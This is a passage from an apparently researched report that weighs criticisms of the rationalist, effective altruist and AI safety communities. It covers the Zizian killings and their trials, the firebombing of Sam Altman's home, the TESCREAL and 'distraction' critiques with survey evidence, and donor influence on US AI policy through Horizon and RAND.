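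This tie was embarrassing, but it was not misconduct. Manifold chose the speakers, and Lightcone could have objected. It would be unfair to blame an AI safety researcher who has never been to Berkeley for either choice. But it is reasonable to ask why a community that says it wants to reach everyone keeps giving a platform to people many in that audience will find repellent.

### The Zizians, from 2025

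The most damaging material concerns a small group called the Zizians. Prosecutors have linked its members or associates to killings in three states. The group is named after a blogger who called herself Ziz and had moved to the Bay Area to join the rationalists and effective altruists. She attended events run by the Center for Applied Rationality, a Berkeley nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques. One of the centre's founders wanted to keep her out of a fellowship because of her strange beliefs, but a committee overruled the founder. The centre stopped inviting her after more staff raised concerns.

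Ziz and her friends came to see the centre and Yudkowsky's institute as corrupt. They accused both of discriminating against trans women, misusing donations and ignoring animal suffering. In 2019 four of them, some in robes and masks, protested at a retreat held by the centre in California, and police arrested them. An anonymous rationalist then published a warning that called the group a cult and coined the word "Zizians". The people called Zizians reject the name and say they are not a group.

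The break was therefore public about three years before the first killing. Some of the group later lived in vehicles on a lot in Vallejo, California, whose owner sued them for unpaid rent. In November 2022, by the owner's account, several of them stabbed him repeatedly and blinded him in one eye. He shot two of them, killing one. On New Year's Eve, someone shot and killed the parents of another associate at their home in Pennsylvania. In January 2025, a man with ties to the group allegedly killed the lot's owner, who was due to testify about the earlier attack. Three days later, a US Border Patrol agent stopped a car carrying two of Ziz's associates in Vermont. The agent and one of the associates died in the gunfight that followed.

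#### Where the trials stand

By early December 2026 no court had convicted anyone of any of these killings.

- In Pennsylvania, prosecutors charged the couple's daughter with two counts of first-degree murder in June. They are certain that she was in the house and arranged the deaths, but not that she fired the gun, and they do not know who helped her, as Keays reported in *Zizian member tied to border patrol agent killing in Vermont now charged* (2026). In a letter to the media in 2025 she denied killing her parents.
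- In Vermont, the driver, who survived the gunfight, has pleaded not guilty and could face the death penalty. Keays (2026), in *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*, describes a September hearing that was the first in over a year. The judge was worried about how slowly the government was sharing evidence, and told the lawyers that she would set a timetable for pretrial motions if they could not agree on one.
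- In California, the trial over the 2022 attack on the landlord is due to begin in January 2027. The man accused of murdering him in 2025 is also awaiting trial.
- In Maryland, Ziz herself faces a federal gun charge. She will act as her own lawyer, according to Fenton (2026), in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*. Prosecutors have not charged her with any of the killings.

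The facts of the Vermont shooting are still in dispute. The defence says agents were trying to detain the pair for "alien smuggling" although they knew that the passenger who died, a German citizen, had a valid visa (Elder-Connors, *New court filing raises questions about lead-up to fatal shooting*, 2026). A later filing raises questions about whether the officers' accounts are accurate and candid (Keays, *‘Substantial concerns’*, 2026).

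Accounts differ even on the number of deaths: Fenton links the group to six, while *Zizians*, Kay's (2026) review of a book by the conservative journalist Andy Ngo, puts the figure at eight. Two of the six usually counted were associates of the group, one shot by the landlord and the other in the gunfight with border agents.

#### How a breakaway group came to stand for the rationalists

Reporters looking for a motive in early 2025 found Ziz's blog, which contained years of posts in rationalist vocabulary. Several of the people involved had read LessWrong or attended the centre's events, so the connection was real, and it was by far the easiest part of a confusing story to explain. One defendant dictated a letter from jail to Yudkowsky, who refused to read it and said that "audience should not be a reward for crime."

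The label applied to the Zizians has become more specific as AI has become more political. Coverage in 2025 mostly called the group a cult or cult-like. In October 2026 the *Washington Examiner* published Cathell's *Meet the AI doomsday death cult connected to a cross-country killing spree* (2026), whose summary calls the Zizians an allegedly homicidal group of "techno-progressives" with the single shared mission of thwarting the rise of AI.

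That description does badly on the four questions. Ziz feared AI, and prosecutors have tied her associates to killings, but "one shared mission" is wrong. The group cared at least as much about animals and gender as about AI, and its best-known quarrels were with a landlord and with two organisations that also feared AI. None of the dead worked at an AI company. The alleged motive for killing the landlord was to stop him from testifying, and the Vermont deaths followed a traffic stop.

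Even if the description were accurate, it would also be irrelevant to whether AI is dangerous, because murderers can share a belief with people who are right. There is no sign of an undisclosed interest and no good evidence of coordination. Kay made a similar link between the killings and "AI doom" five weeks later, but a new book on the subject is enough to explain that. Nothing shows that anyone meant the summary to discredit people, so it counts as an error and not a smear. It still leaves readers with the idea that the killings were about fear of AI.

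#### What the critics say the ideas contributed

More careful critics don't claim that rationalism requires anyone to kill. *The Zizians and the Rationalist death cults* (Read, 2025) asks why the movement has been a breeding ground for so many cult-like groups, a question that is harder to dismiss because the Zizians are not the only example. *Rationalist Cults of Silicon Valley* (Leslie, 2025) partly blames a trait rationalists admire, the willingness to follow an argument to its conclusion, however uncomfortable. Leslie thinks the project is admirable in many ways and that it is good to think about AI safety, but argues that people who push too hard on rationality end up in fantasy.

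The usual example is decision theory. Yudkowsky proposed that an agent should choose as if deciding for every agent who reasons the same way. On this view, it can make sense to be someone who never gives in to blackmail, even though refusing would harm you badly if a threat came, because blackmailers have no reason to threaten someone known to refuse. Philosophers debate this as a puzzle, but the Zizians appear to have lived by it and to have counted ordinary pressure from landlords, police and former friends as blackmail. If all such pressure is blackmail, backing down is always a mistake, and any quarrel can escalate.

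Kay also gives a role to Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment posted on LessWrong in 2010, in which a future AI punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help create it. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of it for years. Most rationalists consider the idea silly, but it badly frightened a few readers.

Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* argues more generally that once people decide it is their job to save humanity, fanaticism is "practically obligatory". That is too strong, since many thousands of people have encountered these ideas and perhaps a dozen joined Ziz. Her group also added beliefs and practices that no rationalist organisation taught, such as the theory that the two halves of a brain can have different genders and moral characters, and a practice of sleeping one half at a time. Its members had cut off their friends, lived in trucks and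 slept very little, which may have been enough to make them dangerous without decision theory.

Still, the ideas probably contributed to the violence. They gave the group reasons to think itself more moral than everyone around it and to treat compromise as weakness, and the stakes it believed in made ordinary restraint seem petty. The trials may help establish how much this mattered to any particular killing.

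### Did warnings about AI incite violence?

The accusation of incitement became much more pressing on 10 April 2026, when a man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's house in San Francisco at about 3:40 a.m. OpenAI told Dockery and Camino Gonzalez (*Molotov cocktail thrown at Sam Altman's home, man arrested*, 2026) that security staff put out the fire and nobody was hurt. The man then went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to smash the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. Police arrested a 20-year-old from Texas, and prosecutors charged him with attempted murder.

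Attention turned almost at once to the protest groups PauseAI, which wants to halt development of the most powerful systems, and Stop AI, which had taken direct action against OpenAI the year before. Both condemned the attack and said the suspect had never been a member, according to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) called him an "AI doomer" in its headline. It quoted Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, as saying that violence and intimidation have no place in the debate.

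There is fairly good evidence that fear of extinction motivated Sam Altman's attacker. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) quotes from his essay "A Eulogy for Man". On PauseAI's Discord server, he called himself "Butlerian Jihadist", after the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. In December he wrote there that it was "close to midnight" and time "to actually act".

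The evidence that the group encouraged him is much weaker, and some of it suggests the opposite. A moderator answered the December message with a warning that calls for violence would lead to a ban. PauseAI said that he had joined the forum about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages, OPB reported in *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). According to PauseAI, none of the messages explicitly called for violence, though it had flagged one as "ambiguous". That count comes from the group with the most to lose, but investigators can check it against Discord's records. The group removed him from the server only after the attack, and critics could fairly ask whether a warning was enough for a user with that name and that message.

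"Incitement" properly means urging people to commit violence, and no published evidence shows a safety organisation doing that here. Critics often use the word more loosely, to mean that anyone who keeps saying AI will kill everybody should expect a listener to act on it. Quillette quotes the passage in Yudkowsky's 2023 *Time* article that says nuclear powers should accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to stop large AI training runs. Yudkowsky was describing how governments might enforce a treaty, not what individuals should do. But a desperate 20-year-old may not keep that distinction in mind, so a writer who uses such language has reason to spell it out.

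The looser charge, however, would let one violent listener discredit any serious warning. People have also killed in the name of animals, unborn children and the climate. Advocates do control whether they condemn violence before it happens as well as after, whether they report threats, and whether they claim more certainty than they have.

In June, police were still trying to identify a young woman who had telephoned the suspect's hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout. They thought she might be a co-conspirator (Maxwell, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026). At a hearing in July, a judge set a date for the preliminary hearing, and new details emerged about the suspect's mental health (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). Those details may complicate any simple account of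 his motive.

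## What do critics in AI ethics and on the left accuse the community of?

Researchers in AI ethics and writers on the left cite the scandals too, but they object mainly to the community's ideas, priorities and money. AI ethics researchers study harms that AI systems already cause, such as biased decisions and false information. They share the AI safety community's distrust of the big AI companies, but some of them accuse the community of carrying on the work of eugenicists, of drawing attention away from people whom AI hurts today, or of advertising for the industry it claims to fear.

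### Gebru's case about money

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, says Google fired her over a paper on the dangers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. She later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). She argued against the movement in the Wired article *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022), a few weeks after FTX collapsed.

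Gebru argued that a handful of billionaires had paid for a research agenda focused on preventing an AI apocalypse, and that much of the money went to people who hoped to prevent it by building powerful AI themselves. OpenAI started in 2015 with $1 billion in pledges and a promise to benefit humanity. Five years later, its GPT-3 model set off a race to build ever larger language models, which then produced hateful text and disinformation. Anthropic had raised $704 million, most of it, by her account, from effective altruist billionaires. FTX's charitable fund was sponsoring a workshop at a leading AI conference with $100,000 in best-paper awards, more than she had seen in any academic discipline.

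Gebru's argument about the AI race has held up, and is now common among people who fear extinction from AI. She is less convincing on who caused the harms. Two of her examples of reckless companies were Meta, whose Galactica model wrote fake research papers on the benefits of eating crushed glass, and Stability AI, one of the start-ups that called OpenAI's limits on realistic faces "paternalistic". Neither company came out of effective altruism, and ordinary competition would explain what both did. Gebru also counted Elon Musk and Peter Thiel among the billionaires. Musk has called longtermism a close match for his philosophy, but a donation and a conference speech are weak evidence that Thiel belonged to the movement.

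The person who reposted the article on the Effective Altruism Forum proposed a database of misinformation about the movement. One commenter thought this a waste of time because careful readers would see through bad-faith attacks. Another thought Gebru was wrong that financial interests had captured effective altruism but right about many of the harms, and suggested that working on those harms was the best way to disprove her.

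### The TESCREAL argument, step by step

Gebru and Torres, a former longtermist, made a broader historical argument in "The TESCREAL Bundle", published in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. The acronym is shorthand for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropianism was the first organised transhumanist movement. Singularitarians expect a machine to improve itself until it far surpasses people, and cosmists want to spread through space and re-engineer the universe.

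The two explain much of the reasoning in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a public conversation. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Early twentieth-century eugenicists tried to improve the human stock by influencing who had children. Some of them went further and proposed that humanity should transcend itself, which is the idea behind transhumanism.
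2. From the 1970s, genetic engineering offered a way to change people directly, without waiting for generations of selective breeding. Torres calls this second-wave eugenics, and the modern transhumanist movement grew out of it in the late 1980s.
3. The later movements adopted the same vision of a superior posthuman future, and often the same people. Nick Bostrom is the main example. He is a transhumanist who took part in the extropian movement, helped to found longtermism and ran an institute that shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism.
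4. People from these movements founded, funded or inspired the companies that are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's.
5. The eugenicists' prejudices about race, class, sex and disability remain common in that effort. The resulting systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while their builders use the language of safety to avoid accountability.

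Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument in the paper's abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society republished. They contend that engineers can test a system built for a specific application, but not something as undefined as AGI, and therefore want researchers to stick to defined tasks.

On this account, people who want to halt AI and people who want to speed it up share an ideology. Torres argued in Truthdig that both camps look forward to digital minds, space colonies and immortality, and differ mainly on how likely AGI is to kill everyone before any of that happens. Torres (2023) points out in *Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century* that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, one of the best-known opponents of AI safety rules, for a while described himself on Twitter as a "TESCREAList".

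### How much of the history is right?

Eugenics and transhumanism are connected. The biologist Julian Huxley, a leading figure in the British Eugenics Society, popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957. Transhumanists reply that choosing an enhancement for yourself is very different from a government deciding who may have children. Torres expects that a voluntary programme would restrict freedom in practice anyway, but that is a prediction rather than part of the history. The AI safety field also began largely among transhumanists, so this part of the claimed lineage is accurate.

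The case for the branch that leads to effective altruism is much weaker. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) traces the movement to applied ethics, speculative technology and philanthropy. Its account includes Yudkowsky's institute and Bostrom, but also the philosopher Peter Singer's utilitarianism and a wider trend towards evidence-based giving. *Lessons of Effective Altruism*, a scholarly review, identifies William MacAskill and Toby Ord's research on charities that fight global poverty as one of the movement's two founding moments.

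In *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*, Scharpf (2026), a development economist who dislikes the movement, traces its methods to the economists Michael Kremer, Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee. They won a Nobel Prize in 2019 for using randomised trials to find out which anti-poverty programmes work. Scharpf complains that effective altruists repackaged this work for technology donors. If so, they took their best-known methods from welfare economics and not from eugenics.

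Torres's evidence against Singer is *Should the Baby Live?*, a 1985 book that defends ending the lives of some disabled newborns. Many disabled people find that position abhorrent, and it is a fair reason to question Singer's ethics. But the book doesn't show that the movement's interest in malaria nets or AI came from eugenicists.

The wish to build a generally intelligent machine also has other roots. The researchers who gave AI its name at a Dartmouth workshop in 1956 already hoped to simulate every aspect of intelligence. Gebru told the Truthdig audience that she hadn't known what cosmism was until she read a 2007 book on AGI by Ben Goertzel and a collaborator. Goertzel helped popularise the term AGI, but Gebru said he had not been very influential in her part of the field. This makes it hard to believe that cosmism drove the industry.

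### Do the seven movements belong together?

Ozy Brennan, who writes about effective altruism and rationalism, gives the most detailed reply in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*. Brennan accepts that the label describes something real. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research and Andreessen wants to accelerate it, but both assume that human minds aren't unique, that the world will soon become very strange, and that minds descended from ours should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look very alike to a medieval peasant because both take voting for granted.

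Brennan objects that Torres treats premises that shape a conversation as beliefs that everyone in it holds. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to live forever or settle the galaxy. Torres and Gebru partly concede this. Torres says a person can be an effective altruist, or even a longtermist, without being a utilitarian, and Gebru says the "REAL" part of the acronym need not be transhumanist. Globaia, which publishes a guide to the paper, adds that many people working on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies.

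After these concessions, the acronym is useful for tracing where ideas came from, but it is a poor guide to what any particular person believes. Using it also plays down the disagreement that matters most for policy. Two people who both hope for digital immortality will want opposite laws if one thinks AGI will probably kill everyone and the other thinks it almost certainly won't.

### Does the ancestry taint present research?

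Even if the history were entirely accurate, it would not show that current AI safety research is wrong. The economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2023), says in *In defence of effective altruism* that rejecting an idea because someone bad asserts it is the worst kind of ad hominem argument. Statistics is far more directly connected to eugenics than AI safety is. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who developed the idea of correlation, were both committed eugenicists, yet medical researchers calculate correlations every day without endorsing eugenics.

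Gebru and Torres also claim that the inherited prejudices persist and affect what companies build, a claim that could be tested. Torres began by collecting offensive statements, including Bostrom's 1996 email and approving citations of Charles Murray by leading longtermists. The collection is reasonable evidence that some prominent people held or tolerated such views. To link these views to a biased product, a critic would have to show which design decision followed from them, because biased training data and a rushed release would produce the same bias in a company with no connection to transhumanism.

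The argument about testing is better, and it doesn't depend on the history. Nobody can say what would count as passing a safety test for a system whose purpose can't be specified. Many AI safety researchers worry about the same problem.

Torres also argues that longtermism itself is dangerous, because if trillions of future lives depend on avoiding extinction, almost any harm to people alive now might seem justified. Gebru recalls someone telling her, more than ten years earlier, that even a tiny chance of a hostile superintelligence should outrank every other concern because so many people could live in the future.

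Brennan replies that philosophers in the movement treat such conclusions as paradoxes to escape from, not as instructions. People who work on AI risk mostly expect very powerful AI within decades, so they don't need to rely on minuscule probabilities. Large funders also divide their money between present and future people. These points are persuasive about how most members behave, but Torres worries about the rare believer who follows the reasoning to the end, and after FTX the movement can't dismiss that worry as hypothetical.

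Brennan is less fair in attributing Torres's whole critique to "a complete rejection of technological progress". Torres has called for slowing or halting innovation, which many readers will find alarming. That doesn't make Torres wrong about longtermism, just as Bostrom's transhumanism doesn't make him wrong about AI.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In June 2023, weeks after the heads of the leading AI companies signed the statement on extinction, the journal *Nature* published an editorial telling people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, a scholarly article about the editorial, quotes a *Washington Post* report that called the danger "a purely hypothetical risk". In *Effective obfuscation*, the blogger Molly White argues that people who fear AI will destroy them tomorrow, or hope it will cure every disease,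 are easy to distract from underpaid data workers and biased algorithms.

Scholars concerned with poorer countries make this criticism more sharply. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* asks whose livelihood is at stake when rich countries treat extinction as the most important risk, and cites misinformation in Kenya that predates chatbots.

"Distraction" could refer to the public's concern, money or lawmakers' time, but only the effect on public concern has had a good experimental test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in Study 1, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in Study 2, and 4,800 Americans in Study 3. The researchers registered their hypotheses before seeing the data.

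The researchers randomly assigned participants to read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later studies, they also rated how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter.

The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. If the distraction charge were right about public opinion, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen at the same time. The table shows the headlines' effect on those ratings. The last column gives the p-value after a correction for the number of tests, and researchers usually treat results below 0.05 as statistically significant.

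| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

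Six of the seven estimates are in the opposite direction from the one the distraction charge implies, though only one of those six is clearly different from zero. The seventh is a drop of 0.42 points in Study 2, which just missed statistical significance and did not recur in the larger Study 3. A small distraction effect is still possible, since the Study 3 result for impact is compatible with a fall of about 0.2 points. In every group in Study 3, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

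This is good evidence that reading about extinction once doesn't make people care much less about bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence about the effects of years of news coverage, and no evidence about what editors leave out to make room for doomsday stories.

Some defenders have overstated the study's findings. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, cites it as proof that the common claim of distraction "simply is not true". Emma Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, where she said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

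Later message testing also suggests that extinction competes poorly for the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. They also argue that warnings about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation.

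The survey experiments did not measure whether concern about extinction diverts money or lawmakers' time. Distraction is more plausible in government than among the public, because ministers have limited hours and summits have limited sessions. A committee of Britain's House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from cyberattacks, child abuse material and disinformation, though it added that nobody could rule out a catastrophe. This shows that legislators had heard the charge, but not that concern about extinction had displaced other work. To find out, someone would have to compare hearings, bills and official budgets before and after 2023.

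The same goes for funding. Gebru is surely right that researchers follow grants, and a student who can choose between a well-paid AI safety fellowship and an unfunded project on bias may well choose the fellowship. But donations to AI safety take money from AI ethics only if the donors would otherwise have given it to AI ethics, and many of these donors became interested in AI because they feared extinction.

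### Hype for the industry, or cover for the rich?

Critics who accuse the community of hype regard warnings of extinction as advertising. White, in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, calls both effective altruism and its accelerationist rival a "thin philosophical veneer" over Silicon Valley's usual impulses. Critics on the right make a related accusation. According to Futrelle (2026), in *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, President Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks accuses companies like Anthropic of talking about safety to get rules that hurt their competitors. Futrelle rejects the administration's conspiracy theory about the movement but thinks the movement's real excesses are worse.

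AI companies may well exploit the warnings, but they didn't invent them. Signing the extinction statement gave their executives a reputation for power and responsibility and required little of them. But Yudkowsky was worrying about AI in 2005, before there were chatbots to sell. Warnings can also cost companies money by frightening investors. Futrelle reports that chip stocks plunged in September 2026 after Dario Amodei talked about the need to "pace" AI development. Anthropic's stock market prospectus devoted more than 90 pages to warnings about its technology, according to Scharpf, but companies have to disclose risks to investors, so those pages aren't evidence of either sincerity or salesmanship.

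Other critics think the movement exists to make rich people feel virtuous. According to the subtitle of *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026), Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified the wealth-hoarding oligarchy they wanted to build. Scharpf calls it "moral laundering" and argues that promising to give away billions later doesn't excuse recklessness now, even if the promise covers 80% of a fortune, as it does for Anthropic's co-founders.

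Some of the facts don't fit this claim about motives. Much of Silicon Valley's elite, including Andreessen, is hostile to the movement, and a philosophy that tells the rich to give away most of their money is an odd choice for people who want to keep it. The better version of the charge is that a billionaire who gives through a private foundation still decides which problems count. The philosopher Alice Crary made this argument in *Against 'Effective Altruism'* in 2021, before FTX collapsed. Crary described organisations that changed their missions to satisfy the movement's measures of effectiveness, and animal advocates who kept their objections quiet for fear of losing funding.

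In Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), Jacob Davis concludes that the movement has become a playground and safety net for a privileged subculture around the technology industry. He reports that Coefficient Giving made about $840 million in grants in 2025. Nearly $490 million of this went to long-term and existential risks, mostly AI safety, and about $150 million to global health and development. As an example, he notes that Manifund, which raises money for effective altruist projects, recently hired Caroline Ellison, who was convicted over FTX.

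According to the grant figures, the movement's largest funder now gives more to AI than to global poverty. This doesn't show that the money is wasted, since a field that needs specialists will inevitably pay them. Davis argues that it is wasted because AI safety can't currently be solved and isn't neglected. As evidence that it isn't neglected, he cites Anthropic's stock market value of around $1.5 trillion, but that is investors' valuation of an AI company, not a measure of safety spending. His argument is stronger when he repeats effective altruists' own worry that safety research can make models more capable. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers, for example, began partly as safety research and helped to make chatbots commercially useful.

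Singer (2026), whose work inspired the movement, thinks critics ignore its results. *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* cites the charity evaluator GiveWell, which has directed $1.4 billion to charities and expects the money to save over 340,000 lives, at about $4,100 a life. These are GiveWell's own estimates, but even if the true number of lives were half as large, the money would have done a great deal of good. This answers the accusation that the altruism is fake, but not the objection from Davis, who accepts the spending on malaria nets and complains that the movement now spends far more on AI.

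### The dispute over Torres's conduct

Torres and some effective altruists accuse each other of dishonesty and harassment. In November 2022, someone using the name Mark Fuentes published an article on Substack that accused Torres of harassing people, creating fake accounts and misrepresenting longtermist writers. An anonymous user later reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum.

The article reproduces screenshots, many of them from 2018. In one exchange, Torres tells the philosopher Peter Boghossian of a plan to sit in the front row of his class, and Boghossian answers that he will forward the message to campus security. In others, the writer Helen Pluckrose asks Torres to leave her alone. In *The “Mark Fuentes” Article Is Libelous*, Torres denies harassing anyone and says that the original article's author rearranged the screenshots, left out crucial context and quoted unpublished drafts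 without permission. Torres also considers Boghossian and Pluckrose unreliable witnesses because of their behaviour online. The screenshots are evidence of hostile exchanges, but they don't establish who provoked whom.

One disagreement concerns a 2021 paper by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp that criticised research on existential risk. Torres had said that the paper began as a collaboration among the three of them, and that Cremer and Kemp were instructed to drop Torres. Cremer wrote on the forum that nobody had instructed her to do so and that she didn't recall anyone forcing the decision, though she allowed that someone might have instructed Kemp. Torres says the two accounts are consistent. Torres and Cremer agree that Torres worked on an early draft, but it is unclear whether they agree about anyone applying pressure.

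In the reply, Torres describes two years of threats, defamation and harassment by pseudonymous accounts. One account promoted an earlier article with the same screenshots, and Torres recalls that the account also threatened physical violence. Brennan, though a critic of Torres, accepts that Torres has received death threats and condemns them.

It is much less clear who was responsible. Torres says the evidence "unambiguously" points to one well-known effective altruist, but also disclaims any definitive conclusion. The evidence is circumstantial and includes matching screenshots with names blacked out in the same style, and two forum accounts created three minutes apart. That is suspicious, but anyone who saved the images while they were on the forum could have reused them. In the subtitle, Torres nevertheless blames "the Effective Altruist community", holding thousands of people responsible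 for what a few anonymous accounts did.

None of this affects the arguments about eugenics and longtermism, since most of Torres's case relies on published quotations that readers can look up. The dispute matters more where Torres is the only witness to a private conversation. Those claims call for caution, as do claims from a pseudonymous accuser whom nobody can question.

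## Did wealthy donors buy influence over AI policy in Washington?

Timnit Gebru complained in 2022 that a few rich donors had steered AI research. A year later, reporters, first at Politico, began to ask whether the same donors were steering the US government. Within two years, the president's AI adviser was repeating a much cruder version of the charge.

The donors are mainly Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, whose foundation, now Coefficient Giving, was called Open Philanthropy for most of the period covered here. Nobody disputes that it funded a lot of AI policy work, but people disagree about what the money bought and how open the recipients were about it.

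### Horizon's fellows in Congress

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* described the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created the year before. Horizon was paying the salaries of more than a dozen fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on three senators for AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require companies to get a licence before building advanced AI, also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI.

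The arrangement was legal because a 1970 law lets nonprofits pay people on loan to the government. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows. Good Ventures, another Moskovitz and Tuna foundation, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

There is less evidence about what the fellows did. Open Philanthropy said on its website that the fellows would help draft legislation and educate members of Congress, and photographs show at least two of them at a closed Senate forum on AI. But Politico did not identify any clause that a fellow had written. Blumenthal's office wouldn't say whether its fellow was working on the licensing plan, and other offices said senior staff supervised their fellows.

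Horizon listed its fellows on its website, but David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the House's ethics office, thought the programme masked the link to Open Philanthropy. He compared it to a pro-Israel lobby using an arm's-length foundation to supply Congress with foreign policy experts. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, did not answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's money still came from its first funder.

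Horizon and Open Philanthropy both said they did not screen applicants for their beliefs about AI. However, a 2022 Open Philanthropy document said the fellowship would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", though it also said applicants needn't hold any particular worldview. The screening, if there was any, seems to have been loose. The Washington Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican offices and six in Democratic ones, and found that some fellows had published essays against apocalyptic claims about AI.

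### RAND and President Biden's order

In December 2023, Politico reported that the RAND Corporation, a think tank that has advised the US government since the 1940s, had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI. The order required developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans and safety tests to the government. In *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, Schreckinger (2023) interviewed Brendan Bordelon, who reported the story and had a recording of a meeting at which RAND employees worried about the organisation's AI work. Some feared it had become a vehicle for effective altruism.

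The grants in dispute went to a handful of organisations:

| Recipient | Money from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundations | Role in the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown University | $97 million, 2019 to 2021 | Think tank whose staff joined the Biden White House |
| RAND | $5.5 million for AI and $10 million for biosecurity, spring 2023 | Helped to draft the AI order |
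| Horizon | $2.9 million at the start, $11.8 million in 2023 | Pays fellows in government |
| Center for AI Safety | Over $10.5 million, November 2022 to early 2024 | Lobbied, and later set up Humans First |

CSET got almost all its money from Open Philanthropy. RAND takes in more than $300 million a year, mostly from government agencies. The two grants were a small part of that, but they mattered a good deal to its work on AI. Later writers gave higher totals, up to $25 million, probably because they counted different grants.

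RAND influenced the order. Senator Ted Cruz pointed out in a Senate Commerce Committee (2024) letter that the order contained all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND scientist, had made to Congress a month earlier. RAND later told Fox News that its chief executive, Jason Matheny, had "no role" in drafting the order. Yet Matheny had told staff that RAND's analyses informed a "key executive action" due the following week. Both statements can be true if Matheny's colleagues did the work.

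It is harder to show that the grants bought this influence. Matheny and Alstott had both worked on technology policy in Biden's White House before moving to RAND, so officials already knew them and something of their views. RAND says its rules stop funders from shaping its conclusions. In a Politico report quoted by Liberty Nation, an AI researcher complained that RAND had gone from technical assistance to an "influence operation" by proposing key provisions itself. But think tanks exist to propose policies, and the conservative Heritage Foundation has drafted whole programmes for incoming presidents.

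Alstott's conduct in April 2023 is more troubling. He sent a detailed licensing proposal to members of another donor's policy network and said he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staff. He stressed that it was not a RAND report and asked the recipients to keep the document, and his name, off the public internet. RAND explained that the proposal wasn't final. That may be so, but Alstott had already shared it with people who help write laws, so critics should have been able to read it too.

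In his letter, Cruz raised fair questions about RAND's role but also made inaccurate claims. He called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI, which it has never been. He also described the order as a plan to control what Americans can see and share, but a duty to report safety tests doesn't give officials that power.

### The dispute over Paul Christiano

The next argument was about the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that was setting up a US AI Safety Institute. In December 2023 three Republican and three Democratic leaders of the House Science Committee signed a letter objecting to a research partnership that NIST planned with RAND. Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* reports that they complained that NIST had not been transparent and had not announced a competition for the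 money. These were ordinary procedural objections, and NIST could have answered them by opening the grants to competition.

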